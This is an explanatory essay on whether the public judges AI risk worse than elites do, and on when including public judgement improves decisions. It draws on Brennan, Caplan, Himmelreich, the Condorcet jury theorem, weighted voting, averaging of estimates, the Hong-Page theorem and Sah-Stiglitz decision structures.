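# Whether the public misjudges AI risk as badly as elites do

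## The objection that the public can be wrong too

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, from fraud and lost jobs to a catastrophe that kills most or all of humanity. A fairly small group of elites makes the decisions that raise or lower this risk: the leaders and staff of AI companies, AI researchers, policy specialists and government officials. Some writers on AI governance want elites to share their influence with the public, meaning adults in general. Others doubt that this would help. The dispute is partly about legitimacy and partly about the factual question of whether the public judges AI any better than elites do.

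One argument for giving more people a say in AI's future is about accuracy. Those who would otherwise decide alone may be wrong about how dangerous the technology is, and nobody outside the group could then correct them. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, quotes the interviewer Rob Wiblin putting a version of this argument to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Wiblin said that people who work at AI labs represent a tiny fraction of humanity in their politics, values, education and knowledge, so it would be good if a wider cross-section of people scrutinised their decisions.

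Critics can grant all of this and reply that the public is fallible too. Set out in steps, their objection runs as follows.

1. The public is fallible about AI: poorly informed, swayed by news and by the wording of questions, attached to the status quo, open to manipulation.
2. Its errors are as large as those of elites, or larger.
3. A wider decision lets those errors in.
4. So the fallibility of elites is not, on its own, a reason to include the public.

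Hardly anyone disputes that the public can be wrong, but that alone is little reason to dismiss its judgment. A second medical opinion is worth having even though second doctors make mistakes. It would be worthless if the second doctor were no better than the first and made mistakes that ended up in the treatment.

Even if the public is as fallible as elites, including its view can improve a decision. Suppose the true chance of some AI disaster is 10%, and that elites put it at 4% and the public at 16%. Both estimates are off by six percentage points, but a decision that weighted them equally would rest on the correct figure. If the public had also said 4%, including its estimate would have changed nothing. If it had said 1%, the average would have fallen to 2.5% and the decision would have been worse. So the critic has to show both that the public errs at least as badly as elites and that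 nothing in the decision process offsets its errors or filters them out. These are empirical claims that could be true of one decision about AI and false of another.

A weaker form of the objection needs neither claim. The possibility that elites are wrong implies nothing about the public without a further premise about how good the public's judgment is. This is logically correct, but it shows only that the argument for including the public is incomplete. A critic who claims that inclusion wouldn't improve matters needs evidence as much as an advocate does.

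Masley argues that if people voted on the values of AI models, the models would take on popular mistakes. He cites polling in which more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, though he allows that some may be thinking of Thomas Jefferson. He also expects that a model matching the median American would be unsure about evolution. Yet he still wants citizens to be able to slow or stop AI when it imposes existential risks they never agreed to.

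The rule for combining judgements also affects how much error gets in. *Enfranchising incompetents* (2011), an article about lowering the voting age, uses a theorem about majority votes to argue that adding some less competent voters is harmless so long as voters' average chance of picking the correct option stays better than random. Mulligan shares the critics' low opinion of democratic decisions, but in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* he would extend the vote as widely as possible and weight each ballot by the voter's competence.

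### Where the objection comes from

The worry that the public will decide badly goes back to Plato. Its best-known modern statement is economist Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), which argues that voters' mistakes about economics lean in the same direction and so do not cancel out.

In a 2011 article, *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that democracy with universal suffrage violates what he calls the competence principle. He models the principle on juries, since nobody thinks a defendant should go to prison because jurors ignored the evidence or followed a prejudice. The principle, quoted in *Who Should be Allowed to Vote?* on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, is that it is unjust to use force to take people's lives, freedom or property, or to change their prospects greatly, when an incompetent or morally unreasonable body made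 the decision, or when a body made it incompetently. Electorates have that sort of power. Brennan concedes that restricting the vote is also unjust, because the restriction cannot be justified to every qualified point of view, but he considers it the smaller injustice.

Brennan's alternative is epistocracy, a system that distributes political power according to knowledge. Writing for the blog Page 99 Test (2016), he says such a system could require voters to pass a test of basic political knowledge, give extra votes to those who pass, or let expert panels veto legislation. He would choose between epistocracy and democracy solely by which produces better results.

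That is a theory of elections, and it applies only partly to AI. In a comment on the economics blog Econlib (2011), Brennan distinguishes the claim that some people should not have power from the claim that others should. A group can lose its right to rule through incompetence without experts gaining that right. So if the public misjudges AI risk, it does not follow that AI companies should decide. Likewise, the companies' mistakes do not establish the public's right to decide. According to a reply to Brennan on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, ignorance and bias do weaken the majority's claim to rule, but the biggest flaw in epistocracy may be that we lack the knowledge to make it work well.

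Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, is the main critic of wider participation in AI specifically, and most of his case is not about accuracy at all. He makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

- It rests on weak grounds, because AI does not create the kind of demand for legitimacy that participation would answer.
- It duplicates institutions that already exist.
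- It consumes resources, and this leads to injustice.
- It is morally myopic, creating popular oversights and moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it.

Of Himmelreich's objections, only moral myopia is directly about the public getting things wrong, and it concerns moral errors rather than bad estimates of danger. The weak-grounds objection involves accuracy indirectly. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reports that Himmelreich counts less accurate conclusions among the costs that the demand for legitimacy would have to justify. The redundancy objection has nothing to do with accuracy. The resources objection is that marginalised people lack the time, money and connections to take part, which may skew whose judgement counts but is primarily a matter of fairness. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI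 value alignment* favours indirect democratic oversight because of a similar worry about cost and the burden on citizens. Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already take collective decisions, rather than introduce rule by experts.

The published replies to Himmelreich mostly address legitimacy. He holds that AI creates no new coercion. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that it coerces in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it and nobody in a modern society can opt out. They agree with him that participation takes a lot of resources and that involving everyone is impractical, and they favour representative groups. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) answer the redundancy charge by arguing that a law such as the European Union's AI Act leaves many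 consequential choices open. For example, a rule that generative systems must watermark their output would not mean voters had decided that these systems could replace translators. They also suggest paying participants, which would ease the problem of resources.

Neither reply measures whether wider participation makes decisions less accurate, so that part of Himmelreich's case goes largely unanswered. But the argument over coercion affects Brennan's demand for competence, which covers decisions that people enforce through force or threats. If Maas and Moreno Inglés are right that AI systems coerce, and if their broader kind of coercion counts for Brennan's purposes, then his demand applies to the companies that build the systems as well as to any electorate that might oversee them.

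The philosopher Annette Zimmermann addresses the objection about accuracy more directly. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), by Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, treats eight sceptical arguments as plausible misconceptions, while allowing that democratisation may have drawbacks. In a shorter essay, *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann describes a common complaint that democracies are vulnerable to misinformation, capricious, and prone to ignoring expertise. She accepts much of it but answers that control by corporate boards and tech elites is worse. A comparison is the right kind of answer, but the essay asserts it and then turns to how journalists and activists could strengthen democratic control.

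Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss who should choose the rules and values that AI systems follow. They find it plausible that experts have biases that would disadvantage some groups. But they write that an advocate of democratic methods has to estimate how serious that risk is, show that democratic methods do not share it, and address cases such as Brexit and climate change, where people seem to vote against their own interests. A critic who cites the public's mistakes likewise has to estimate how serious they are and show that experts do not share them.

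The objection that the public can be wrong applies only to the argument that inclusion makes decisions better, and some people defend inclusion on grounds that don't depend on the public's accuracy. Wielinga and Buijsman hold that people whose lives AI shapes should have a real voice even if outcomes do not improve, because without one, other people dominate them. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants judged the process fairer as a result, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman allow that these groups may have seen that the division was already good. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, argues that epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable) would deny peoples the chance of collective moral achievement. Others argue that nobody should impose a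 grave risk on people who have not consented to it.

### Estimating a risk and accepting one

The claim that the public is wrong about AI can refer to its risk estimates or its risk tolerance. A risk estimate is a belief about how likely a harm is and how large it would be, and it can be true or false. Risk tolerance is how much risk a person will accept for a given benefit, which depends on what she values. Two people may agree that a technology carries a 5% chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to build it without either making a factual mistake. One may hope for cures, while the other is unwilling to risk her children's lives.

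Let *p* be a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe and *t* the highest chance she would accept in return for the benefits she expects. She will want to stop when *p* is greater than *t*. Someone with *p* at 2% and *t* at 1% wants to stop, and so does someone with *p* at 20% and *t* at 10%, though their estimates differ tenfold. An engineer with *p* at 5% and *t* at 10% wants to carry on, even though she thinks the danger is greater than the first person does. A poll that asks only whether AI development should slow down therefore doesn't measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. Salience, or how prominent an issue is in people's minds, is a further complication, since a person can think a catastrophe fairly likely and seldom think about it.

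*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) uses this distinction to answer what it calls the technocratic critique, the complaint that non-experts will decide complex matters badly. Many decisions about AI, from which data to collect to what goals a system should have, depend on values, which technical knowledge does not settle. This is a good answer on risk tolerance, but it doesn't help if the public's estimates are badly off. For that problem, the paper has to rely on its other point, that citizens' assemblies have reached informed decisions on problems of similar complexity.

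Philosophers disagree about whether values can be mistaken in the way estimates can. Steingrüber and Baum point out that anyone who claims voting tracks the right answer to a moral question must assume there is one, which fits poorly with the uncertainty that led people to propose voting. The charge of misjudgement is easier to defend when it concerns estimates. But a person's tolerance for risk can also rest on an error, for instance if she rejects a risk because she has been told, falsely, that the technology has no benefits.

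### Misjudging something that has not happened

No AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction has occurred, so nobody can mark an estimate of its likelihood right or wrong. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about a tenth of the days when she gives a 10% chance. Checking this takes many days, but human extinction can happen only once, so the same test does not work for it. Waiting also helps very little. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% and another puts it at 20%. If 2050 arrives safely, the first person gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 80%. An observer who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should then give the first a probability of about 55%.

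An estimate can be bad before the outcome is known, if it ignores available evidence or contradicts the same person's other beliefs. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 50% because of a film has misjudged the risk even if extinction follows. Researchers cannot observe this kind of error directly in a whole population, so they use indirect measures. The public's result on any such measure is relevant to the objection only if elites face a comparable test.

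Resolved short-term forecasts are the closest thing to a direct measure of how well people judge AI risk. People give probabilities for events that will be settled within months or a few years, such as whether an AI system will reach a certain score by a certain date, and researchers compare the answers with what happened. The results are informative about catastrophe only if skill at forecasting ordinary, near-term events carries over to remote and unprecedented ones. Researchers can also ask factual questions about how AI systems work or what they can do, which already have correct answers. But someone who knows exactly how a company trains its models may still be too optimistic about the consequences.

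Researchers can test whether people's answers are consistent across wordings without knowing the correct answer. If two random halves of a sample give very different probabilities for the same event because they saw different response scales, at least one set of answers is inaccurate. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of accuracy, because people can be wrong in the same way each time.

Researchers can compare how people judged the risks of earlier technologies with what happened, because the harms that people feared or dismissed have had time to appear. The results depend heavily on which technologies the researchers pick. Regulation may also have prevented a harm that people feared, which would make a justified fear look like a false alarm.

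## Models of when adding people makes a judgement more accurate

Measures like these can show how often a group is wrong, but whether adding that group improves a decision also depends on how its errors relate to everyone else's and on the rule for combining judgements. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have modelled this problem, and some of their models give exact answers. In these models, adding a group that is less accurate than elites can still improve elites' decisions, and adding one that is right more often than not can make them worse.

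### Majority votes

The oldest model is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of them correct. A voter's competence is the probability that she picks the correct one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet assumed that all voters have the same competence, that this competence is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

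For an odd number of voters *n*, that chance is the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of the probability that exactly *k* voters are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A majority of 101 voters with competence 0.55 is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 such voters is right about 99.9% of the time. Each vote is like a toss of a coin that slightly favours the truth, so chance is less likely to produce a wrong majority as the number of votes grows. When competence is below one half, the theorem's conclusion reverses and adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With competence 0.45, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 16% of the time.

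Condorcet compared a small group with a larger one of the same quality. Giving the public a say over AI adds people whose competence may differ from that of the existing group, and this can make the majority less accurate. Suppose three experts are each right with probability 0.8. Their majority is right with probability 0.896. Adding two voters who are each right with probability 0.6, which is better than chance, lowers that to 0.869. The new voters change the result only when the experts split two to one and both new voters side with the dissenting expert. They overturn a correct verdict 6.1% of the time and correct a wrong one 3.5% of the time. To improve the majority's accuracy, they would each need to be right with probability above two thirds.

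More voters at 0.6 eventually make up the loss, but it takes 22 of them before the majority beats the three experts alone. If 1,000 independent voters of competence 0.55 join the original three instead, the majority is right with probability above 0.99, although each newcomer is far less competent than an expert. If the 1,000 have competence 0.45, the probability falls below 0.01. How competent newcomers must be therefore depends on how many there are. Two members of the public who join a small expert panel have to be nearly as good as the panel. An electorate that far outnumbers the panel only has to be better than chance, but if it is worse than chance, the experts have too few votes to correct it.

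Voters need not be equally competent for this to work. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) restates the general result that, if votes are independent and some mild conditions hold, accuracy still converges to certainty whenever average competence exceeds one half. *Enfranchising incompetents* relies on a result of this kind to argue for a lower voting age. But each addition need not help, as the two newcomers show. In a small group, accuracy also depends on how competence is spread, not just on its average. *More, better or different?* (2024) discusses an extreme case, which three jurors can illustrate. If each has competence 2/3, their majority is right 74% of the time. If two are always right and the third is always wrong, average competence is the same, but the majority is always right.

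Independence is the least realistic assumption. Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, still correlate their votes. On AI, voters also often follow the same news. Suppose that on 80% of questions the shared evidence supports the right answer, and each voter is right with probability 0.7. On the other 20% it supports the wrong answer, and each voter is right with probability 0.3. Average competence is then 0.62. A majority of 101 independent voters with that competence would be right more than 99% of the time, but this majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding a million voters would not change that. A theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann generalises the example. As such a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared evidence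 supports the right answer, plus half the probability that it supports neither answer.

Voters can also have a good overall record and still misjudge the rare events that matter most. Suppose one AI system in ten causes a disaster, and voters say "no disaster" 90% of the time whichever system they are judging. Their competence is 0.82, since they are right in 81% of cases by saying no and in another 1% by saying yes. But a large majority would say no about every system, so the group would miss every disaster. The encyclopedia describes a related weakness with "incredible truths", meaning truths that were unlikely beforehand. People seldom recognise these, even when they do well on average.

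All of this presupposes a correct answer, so jury theorems suit risk estimates much better than risk tolerance.

### Votes weighted by competence

Simple majority rule lets weak voters outvote strong ones. A better-informed rule would give more weight to people who are right more often, and probability theory supplies the weights. Suppose that before the vote both options are equally likely to be correct. A vote for option A from someone with competence *p* is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely if A is correct as it is if B is correct. The effects of independent votes multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The best rule is therefore to add up the votes for each side with weights of

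weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

and choose the side with the larger total. When everyone is equally competent the weights are equal, and the rule reduces to simple majority voting, which *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves to be optimal in that case.

An expert with an accuracy of 0.8 gets a weight of 1.39, and a voter with an accuracy of 0.6 gets 0.41. In the earlier example, the two newcomers have a combined weight of 0.81, too little to reverse a two-to-one split among the experts, so accuracy stays at 0.896. Four newcomers who all agree can reverse it, and adding four raises accuracy slightly, to 0.899. A voter at exactly one half gets no weight. A voter below one half is wrong more often than right, so her weight is negative and the rule treats her vote as evidence for the other side. The 1,000 voters at 0.45, who made the decision far less accurate under simple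 majority rule, would therefore raise its accuracy above 0.99.

When votes are weighted optimally, adding voters cannot lower accuracy, because the optimal weights do at least as well as giving the newcomers zero weight, which would reproduce the old decision. On this model, if the public is less competent than elites, that justifies giving its members less weight but not, in general, excluding them.

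The guarantee holds only if votes are independent and the designer knows how competent people are. If she believes the 1,000 are each right 55% of the time when they are really right 45% of the time, she gives them positive weights and the decision is wrong more than 99% of the time. Mulligan's proposal to weight ballots by competence has this problem, which is severe where nobody has a track record. The philosopher David Estlund uses the problem to argue against epistocracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that some citizens judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest.

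### Averages of estimates

Risk estimates are usually numbers rather than votes, and groups often combine numbers by averaging. In a famous example from 1906, visitors to a cattle fair guessed the slaughtered weight of an ox, and the statistician Francis Galton found that the middle guess was within 0.8% of the truth.

To see when this works, write each person's estimate as the truth plus *b* plus *e*. Here *b* is the shared bias, the amount by which people in the group are off on average. The other term, *e*, is a personal error that averages zero, with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two people's personal errors. When *n* people average their estimates, the error of the average is *b* plus the mean of the *n* personal errors. Its expected square is *b*² plus the variance of that mean, because the cross term averages zero. The variance of the mean contains *n* terms of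 σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by *n*². Rearranging gives

expected squared error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Only the last term, the independent part of people's errors, shrinks as the group grows. Suppose people estimate a percentage with a bias of 5 points, their personal errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, and ρ is 0.2.

| People averaged | Shared bias, b² | Correlated error, ρσ² | Independent error, (1 − ρ)σ²/n | Total | Square root of total, in points |
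|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 80 | 320 | 425 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 25 | 80 | 32 | 137 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 25 | 80 | 3.2 | 108.2 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 80 | 0.3 | 105.3 | 10.3 |

Averaging the estimates of ten people halves the typical error, but adding another 990 people barely changes it. When people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, even an infinite crowd removes no more noise than five independent people would. If the correlation were zero, the crowd's error would fall towards the bias of 5 points as the crowd grew, but no further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats averaging as another jury theorem and calls the theorem's assumption of no bias both essential and suspicious.

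A group that always overrates new dangers has a bias, while one that overrates a danger after a frightening film and underrates the next after a reassuring speech has correlated errors, which may average out over many questions. Researchers need many questions to tell the two apart, because on a single question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction, either one can put the whole group off in one direction. Asking more of its members does not correct the error in either case.

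### Pooling two groups

When elites put a risk at 4% and the public at 16%, an equal average cancelled their errors because they were equal and opposite. Unequal errors can also cancel if the weights differ. Suppose AI will in fact replace 40% of the jobs in some industry. Experts expect 30%, an error of −10 points, and the public expects 60%, an error of +20. Giving the public a weight of one third makes the pooled estimate 40%, so the errors cancel even though the public's is twice as large. Any positive weight on the public below two thirds gives a more accurate estimate than the experts alone. But if the public had expected 20%, an error of −20, any weight on its view would have made the estimate less accurate. A weight of one third would have given about 27%. The public is off by 20 points in both cases, so the size of its error isn't enough to decide whether to include its view.

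The example leaves out chance. In general, let *e* be the experts' error and *u* the public's, each varying from question to question, and let *w* be the weight on the public. The pooled error is (1 − *w*)*e* + *wu*. As *w* rises from zero, the expected squared error at first falls if

E(eu) < E(e²)

where E stands for the average over many questions. The weight that minimises it is

w = (E(e²) − E(eu)) / (E(e²) + E(u²) − 2E(eu))

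This gives a weight of one third for errors of −10 and +20. For errors of −10 and −20, it gives a negative weight, so the best weight in practice is zero.

Combining expert and public judgements can improve accuracy even when both err in the same direction, if the experts' errors vary enough. Suppose the experts' errors average −10 with a standard deviation of 15, while the public is always off by −20. The experts' expected squared error is 325. Giving the public's judgement a weight of about 0.38 lowers this to about 277, because the reduction in variance is larger than the increase in squared bias.

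The condition does not contain E(*u*²), the public's own squared error. The squared error affects how much weight the public should get, but whether it should get any depends on how its errors relate to the experts' errors. This weakens the objection that the public is as fallible as elites. Even if the public errs far more, the critic still has to show that it errs in the same direction or on the same occasions. An advocate, in turn, has to explain how a real institution would give the public roughly the right weight, since too much can be worse than none, and elections and vetoes do not work like an average with adjustable weights.

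### The miracle of aggregation and Caplan's reply

Some economists and political scientists have defended democracy against the charge that voters know very little by arguing that voters' errors cancel out. Suppose that of a million voters only 10,000 know which of two policies is better, and the other 990,000 vote at random. The random votes for each policy will nearly always be within about 3,000 of each other, so the informed 1% decide the result. According to this argument, as Caplan explains it in his lecture notes *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*, an electorate of millions acts as if it were fully informed if its ignorance amounts to random error.

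Caplan replies that voters' errors lean one way, and that even a small lean is enough to undo the miracle of aggregation. If 51% of the uninformed voters in the example favour the worse policy, they give it a lead of about 19,800 votes, which the 10,000 informed voters cannot overcome.

Caplan's evidence is a 1996 survey that put the same questions about the American economy to 1,510 members of the US public and 250 economists with doctorates. If the public's errors were random, the two groups' average answers should roughly match, but Caplan found large gaps on many questions. Economists might be the biased group, because they are well paid and secure or because they lean towards a particular ideology, so he controlled for traits such as income, job security, party and political outlook. This in effect compared economists with similar members of the public, and large gaps remained.

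Caplan sorted the gaps between economists and the public into four biases, which the blog post *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* lists as anti-foreign, make-work, anti-market and pessimistic. The make-work bias is closest to AI because it includes blaming technology for unemployment. Caplan calls that silly as a view of the long run and points to the mechanisation of farming. Calling people mistaken on this basis for expecting AI to destroy jobs permanently assumes that AI will affect employment as farm machinery did, which economists' knowledge of farm machinery does not establish.

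*Economics and voter irrationality*, a post on a statistics blog about a draft of Caplan's book, summarises his explanation of why such errors last. He argues that voters have little reason to correct their views because votes have so little effect on policy, and policy is so loosely tied to what voters then see of the economy. This part of the argument carries over to AI fairly well, since a voter who misjudges a remote catastrophe gets no feedback, though an AI researcher gets none either.

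Critics have attacked Caplan's benchmark in several ways. A gap between two groups shows that at least one is wrong, but finding out which takes further argument. Controlling for income and party can remove some sources of bias, but not the effects of economists' training, which the public does not share. The gap measures the public's ignorance if that training is sound, but if it contains a mistake, 250 economists can all make that mistake, as the formula for averages describes.

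The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman disputes Caplan's explanation of the public's errors rather than his measurement of them. In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), he argues that Caplan treats economic arguments as so well known and so plausible that only wilful irrationality could explain why people reject them. Friedman thinks ignorance explains it better. This would not make the public's answers more accurate, and ignorance can produce errors that all lean one way if everyone is missing the same fact. But the explanation affects what might help, because information can cure ignorance, while people who enjoy a false belief may resist it.

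Caplan's conclusion is also narrower than some uses of his work suggest. In an essay version of *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, he writes that the main alternative to majority rule is markets, not dictatorship. Leaving a decision about AI to the market largely means leaving it to AI companies and their customers, who may have biases his survey did not examine.

Repeating his method for AI would mean comparing the public with AI specialists, and the same doubt about the benchmark would apply.

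### Different ways of solving a problem

In a 2004 paper, Lu Hong and Scott Page proposed that adding people can also help because people who think differently get stuck in different places. In their model, a problem is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one solution is best. A problem-solver, or agent, starts from any solution, follows a rule to one at least as good, and stops. Hong and Page assume that every agent fails to reach the best solution from some starting points, but that from any solution short of the best, at least one agent can find a better one. The agents take turns until none can find an improvement.

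*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Agent 1 can move from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*. Agent 2 can only move from *b* to *c*, and agent 3 only from *a* to *b*. Averaged over the four starting points, agent 1 scores best, at 0.75, and the others score 0.6875 each. A hundred copies of agent 1 that start at *a* all stop at *b*, but agents 1 and 2 together get from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*.

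The theorem extends this to random groups. If someone draws agents at random from an unlimited supply of copies, with probability one there is a group size at which the random group outperforms an equally large group of the individually best agents. Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability" and wrote that it was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore built part of her case for democracy on the theorem in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that political problems are varied and hard to predict, so nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking a problem will require. Including many people on equal terms is the simplest way to bring in different kinds of thinking. She concludes that for most political problems, a large, inclusive group will outperform a small group of the most able people.

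Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), published in a journal of the American Mathematical Society, shows that Hong and Page's theorem is false as they stated it. If two solutions have the same value, agents can move back and forth between them without making progress, and the whole group may do no better than its best member. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good fixes this. Thompson then argues that the corrected theorem is trivial, because Hong and Page already assume that no agent can always solve the problem alone and that all the agents together always can.

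She illustrates the role of the copies with six agents, selected by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will very probably select every agent at least once. In 10,000 rolls the best agent will come up far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one agent, and in this model fifty copies do no better than one. Real job applicants aren't copies of one another, and fifty able people would divide up the work.

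Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which ten randomly chosen agents beat the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced that result. But when she picked groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the success.

Romaniega lists the assumptions and proves a version of the result in a few lines. One assumption is that an added agent never makes the solution worse, so the theorem cannot be used to answer critics who fear that the public would add errors. Another is that all agents value solutions in the same way, which fails when people differ in how much risk they will accept. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem, without copies of agents, in which ability beats diversity, and argues that the numbers-trump-ability result, properly applied, would support a form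 of epistocracy.

Romaniega says that in the small example a group without agent 1 could not outperform it, but by his own measure agents 2 and 3 together do. Each is weaker than agent 1, but they get stuck at different points, and together they reach *c* from *a*, *b* or *c*. This gives them an average of 0.8125, against agent 1's 0.75, although they find the best solution only if they start there.

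Defenders of the model have answered some of the criticisms. Daniel Singer, in a rejoinder that Romaniega cites, defends diversity as the cause and argues that Thompson used the wrong notion of it. Mayo-Wilson reads Hong and Page more modestly, as refuting the idea that choosing the best individuals must, as a conceptual matter, produce the best team. An artificial example is enough to refute that idea, and it doesn't matter if the result is trivial. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains the simulation results by noting that the best individual searchers tend to use similar methods and so get stuck at the same points, while a mixed group explores more possibilities. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

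Later simulations clarify when the effect appears. Hong and Page had assigned values to solutions at random, so a good solution gave no hint about its neighbours and experts had no pattern to use. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that groups of experts outperformed random groups on more orderly problems, and they warn against reading such models too broadly. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, found that the best group of nine included both experts and randomly chosen agents, except on the least predictable problems. The best mix was roughly half and half when everyone searched at once, and mostly experts when agents took turns. Landemore has since moved in this direction. *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a review of such models by Landemore and Sakai (2024), concludes that they generally support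 wider inclusion but also support bringing experts back in some contexts.

There is little evidence from people. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues that confirmed the prediction when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they worked on an abstract statistical problem.

The model suits some AI tasks better than others because it assumes that agents recognise an improvement when they see one. That is roughly true when people suggest ways an AI system could go wrong, since engineers can often check the suggestions and discard the bad ones. Nurses, teachers or benefit claimants may well notice faults that a laboratory's staff would miss, and a useless suggestion wastes only the time spent checking it. The assumption is much less true when people estimate the chance of a catastrophe.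 If one person says 2% and another says 20%, no test available today can show the group which figure is more accurate.

### The quantities that evidence has to supply

The models leave open how often the public is right on questions about AI that have answers. That accuracy should be compared with chance if the public would outnumber elites in a majority vote, and with the experts' accuracy if a few citizens would join an expert body. Researchers also need to know whether the public's estimates tend to be too high or too low, and whether elites' estimates err in the same direction, which a count of mistakes alone would not show.

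Correlation between people's errors, both among members of the public and between the public and elites, is the hardest of the three to measure, because researchers need many questions with known answers that both groups have attempted. Without this measurement, researchers can't tell whether a poll of 10,000 people carries much more information than a poll of 100, or whether the public and specialists agree only because they have made the same mistake.

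## How the decision rule changes which errors are made

The same mistakes by the public can do a lot of harm or very little, depending on what power the public has over a decision. If it has a vote, its judgement is combined with everyone else's, roughly as the jury theorem describes. An overcautious public does most of its damage through a veto, which lets it stop something elites have approved, such as the release of a powerful model if that required the consent of a citizens' panel. A reckless public does most of its damage when it has the power to start something elites would have refused, such as a publicly funded AI project.

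### When everyone must agree and when anyone may act

Anyone who screens projects can accept a bad one or reject a good one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects both errors. It compares a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every body approves it, with a polyarchy, where any one body can approve it alone. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which approve a project if enough members vote for it. Roughly speaking, the public could block a project in a hierarchy, start one alone in a polyarchy and vote on one in a committee.

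As a hypothetical example, suppose a body reviews plans for new AI systems, half of which would do more harm than good. It approves 20% of the bad plans and rejects 20% of the good ones. A second body is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. If both must agree to approve a plan, they approve a bad one only when both err, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They both approve a good plan 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so the pair rejects 36% of good plans. If either can approve a plan alone, the pair instead approves 36% of bad plans and rejects 4% of good ones.

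Which structure is better depends on how much harm each error does. If a wrong approval causes a loss of 100 and a wrong refusal a loss of 10, the expected loss per plan with one body is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 11. The table gives the expected loss under other rules, and also when either error causes a loss of 10.

| Rule | Bad plans approved | Good plans rejected | Loss if a wrong approval costs 100 | Loss if a wrong approval costs 10 |
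|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 20% | 11 | 2 |
| Two bodies, both must agree | 4% | 36% | 3.8 | 2 |
| Two bodies, either may act | 36% | 4% | 18.2 | 2 |
| Three bodies, majority decides | 10.4% | 10.4% | 5.7 | 1.0 |

When wrong approvals are much more harmful than wrong rejections, requiring two bodies to both approve leads to about two thirds less loss than a single body would, and letting either approve alone leads to about two thirds more. When the two errors are equally harmful, neither rule improves on a single body, because each adds as many errors of one kind as it removes of the other. A majority vote among three bodies reduces both kinds of error.

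Now suppose the second body is a public that prefers things as they are. It approves only 10% of bad plans but rejects 60% of good ones, so it is wrong about 35% of plans, against 20% for elites. Joint consent then approves 2% of bad plans and rejects 68% of good ones, for a loss of 4.4. This is far lower than the loss of 11 under elites alone, even though the public is much less accurate than elites. If both errors carry a loss of 10, however, the loss is 3.5 under joint consent and 2 under elites alone. With these error rates, the public's veto is worth having only if a wrong approval does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

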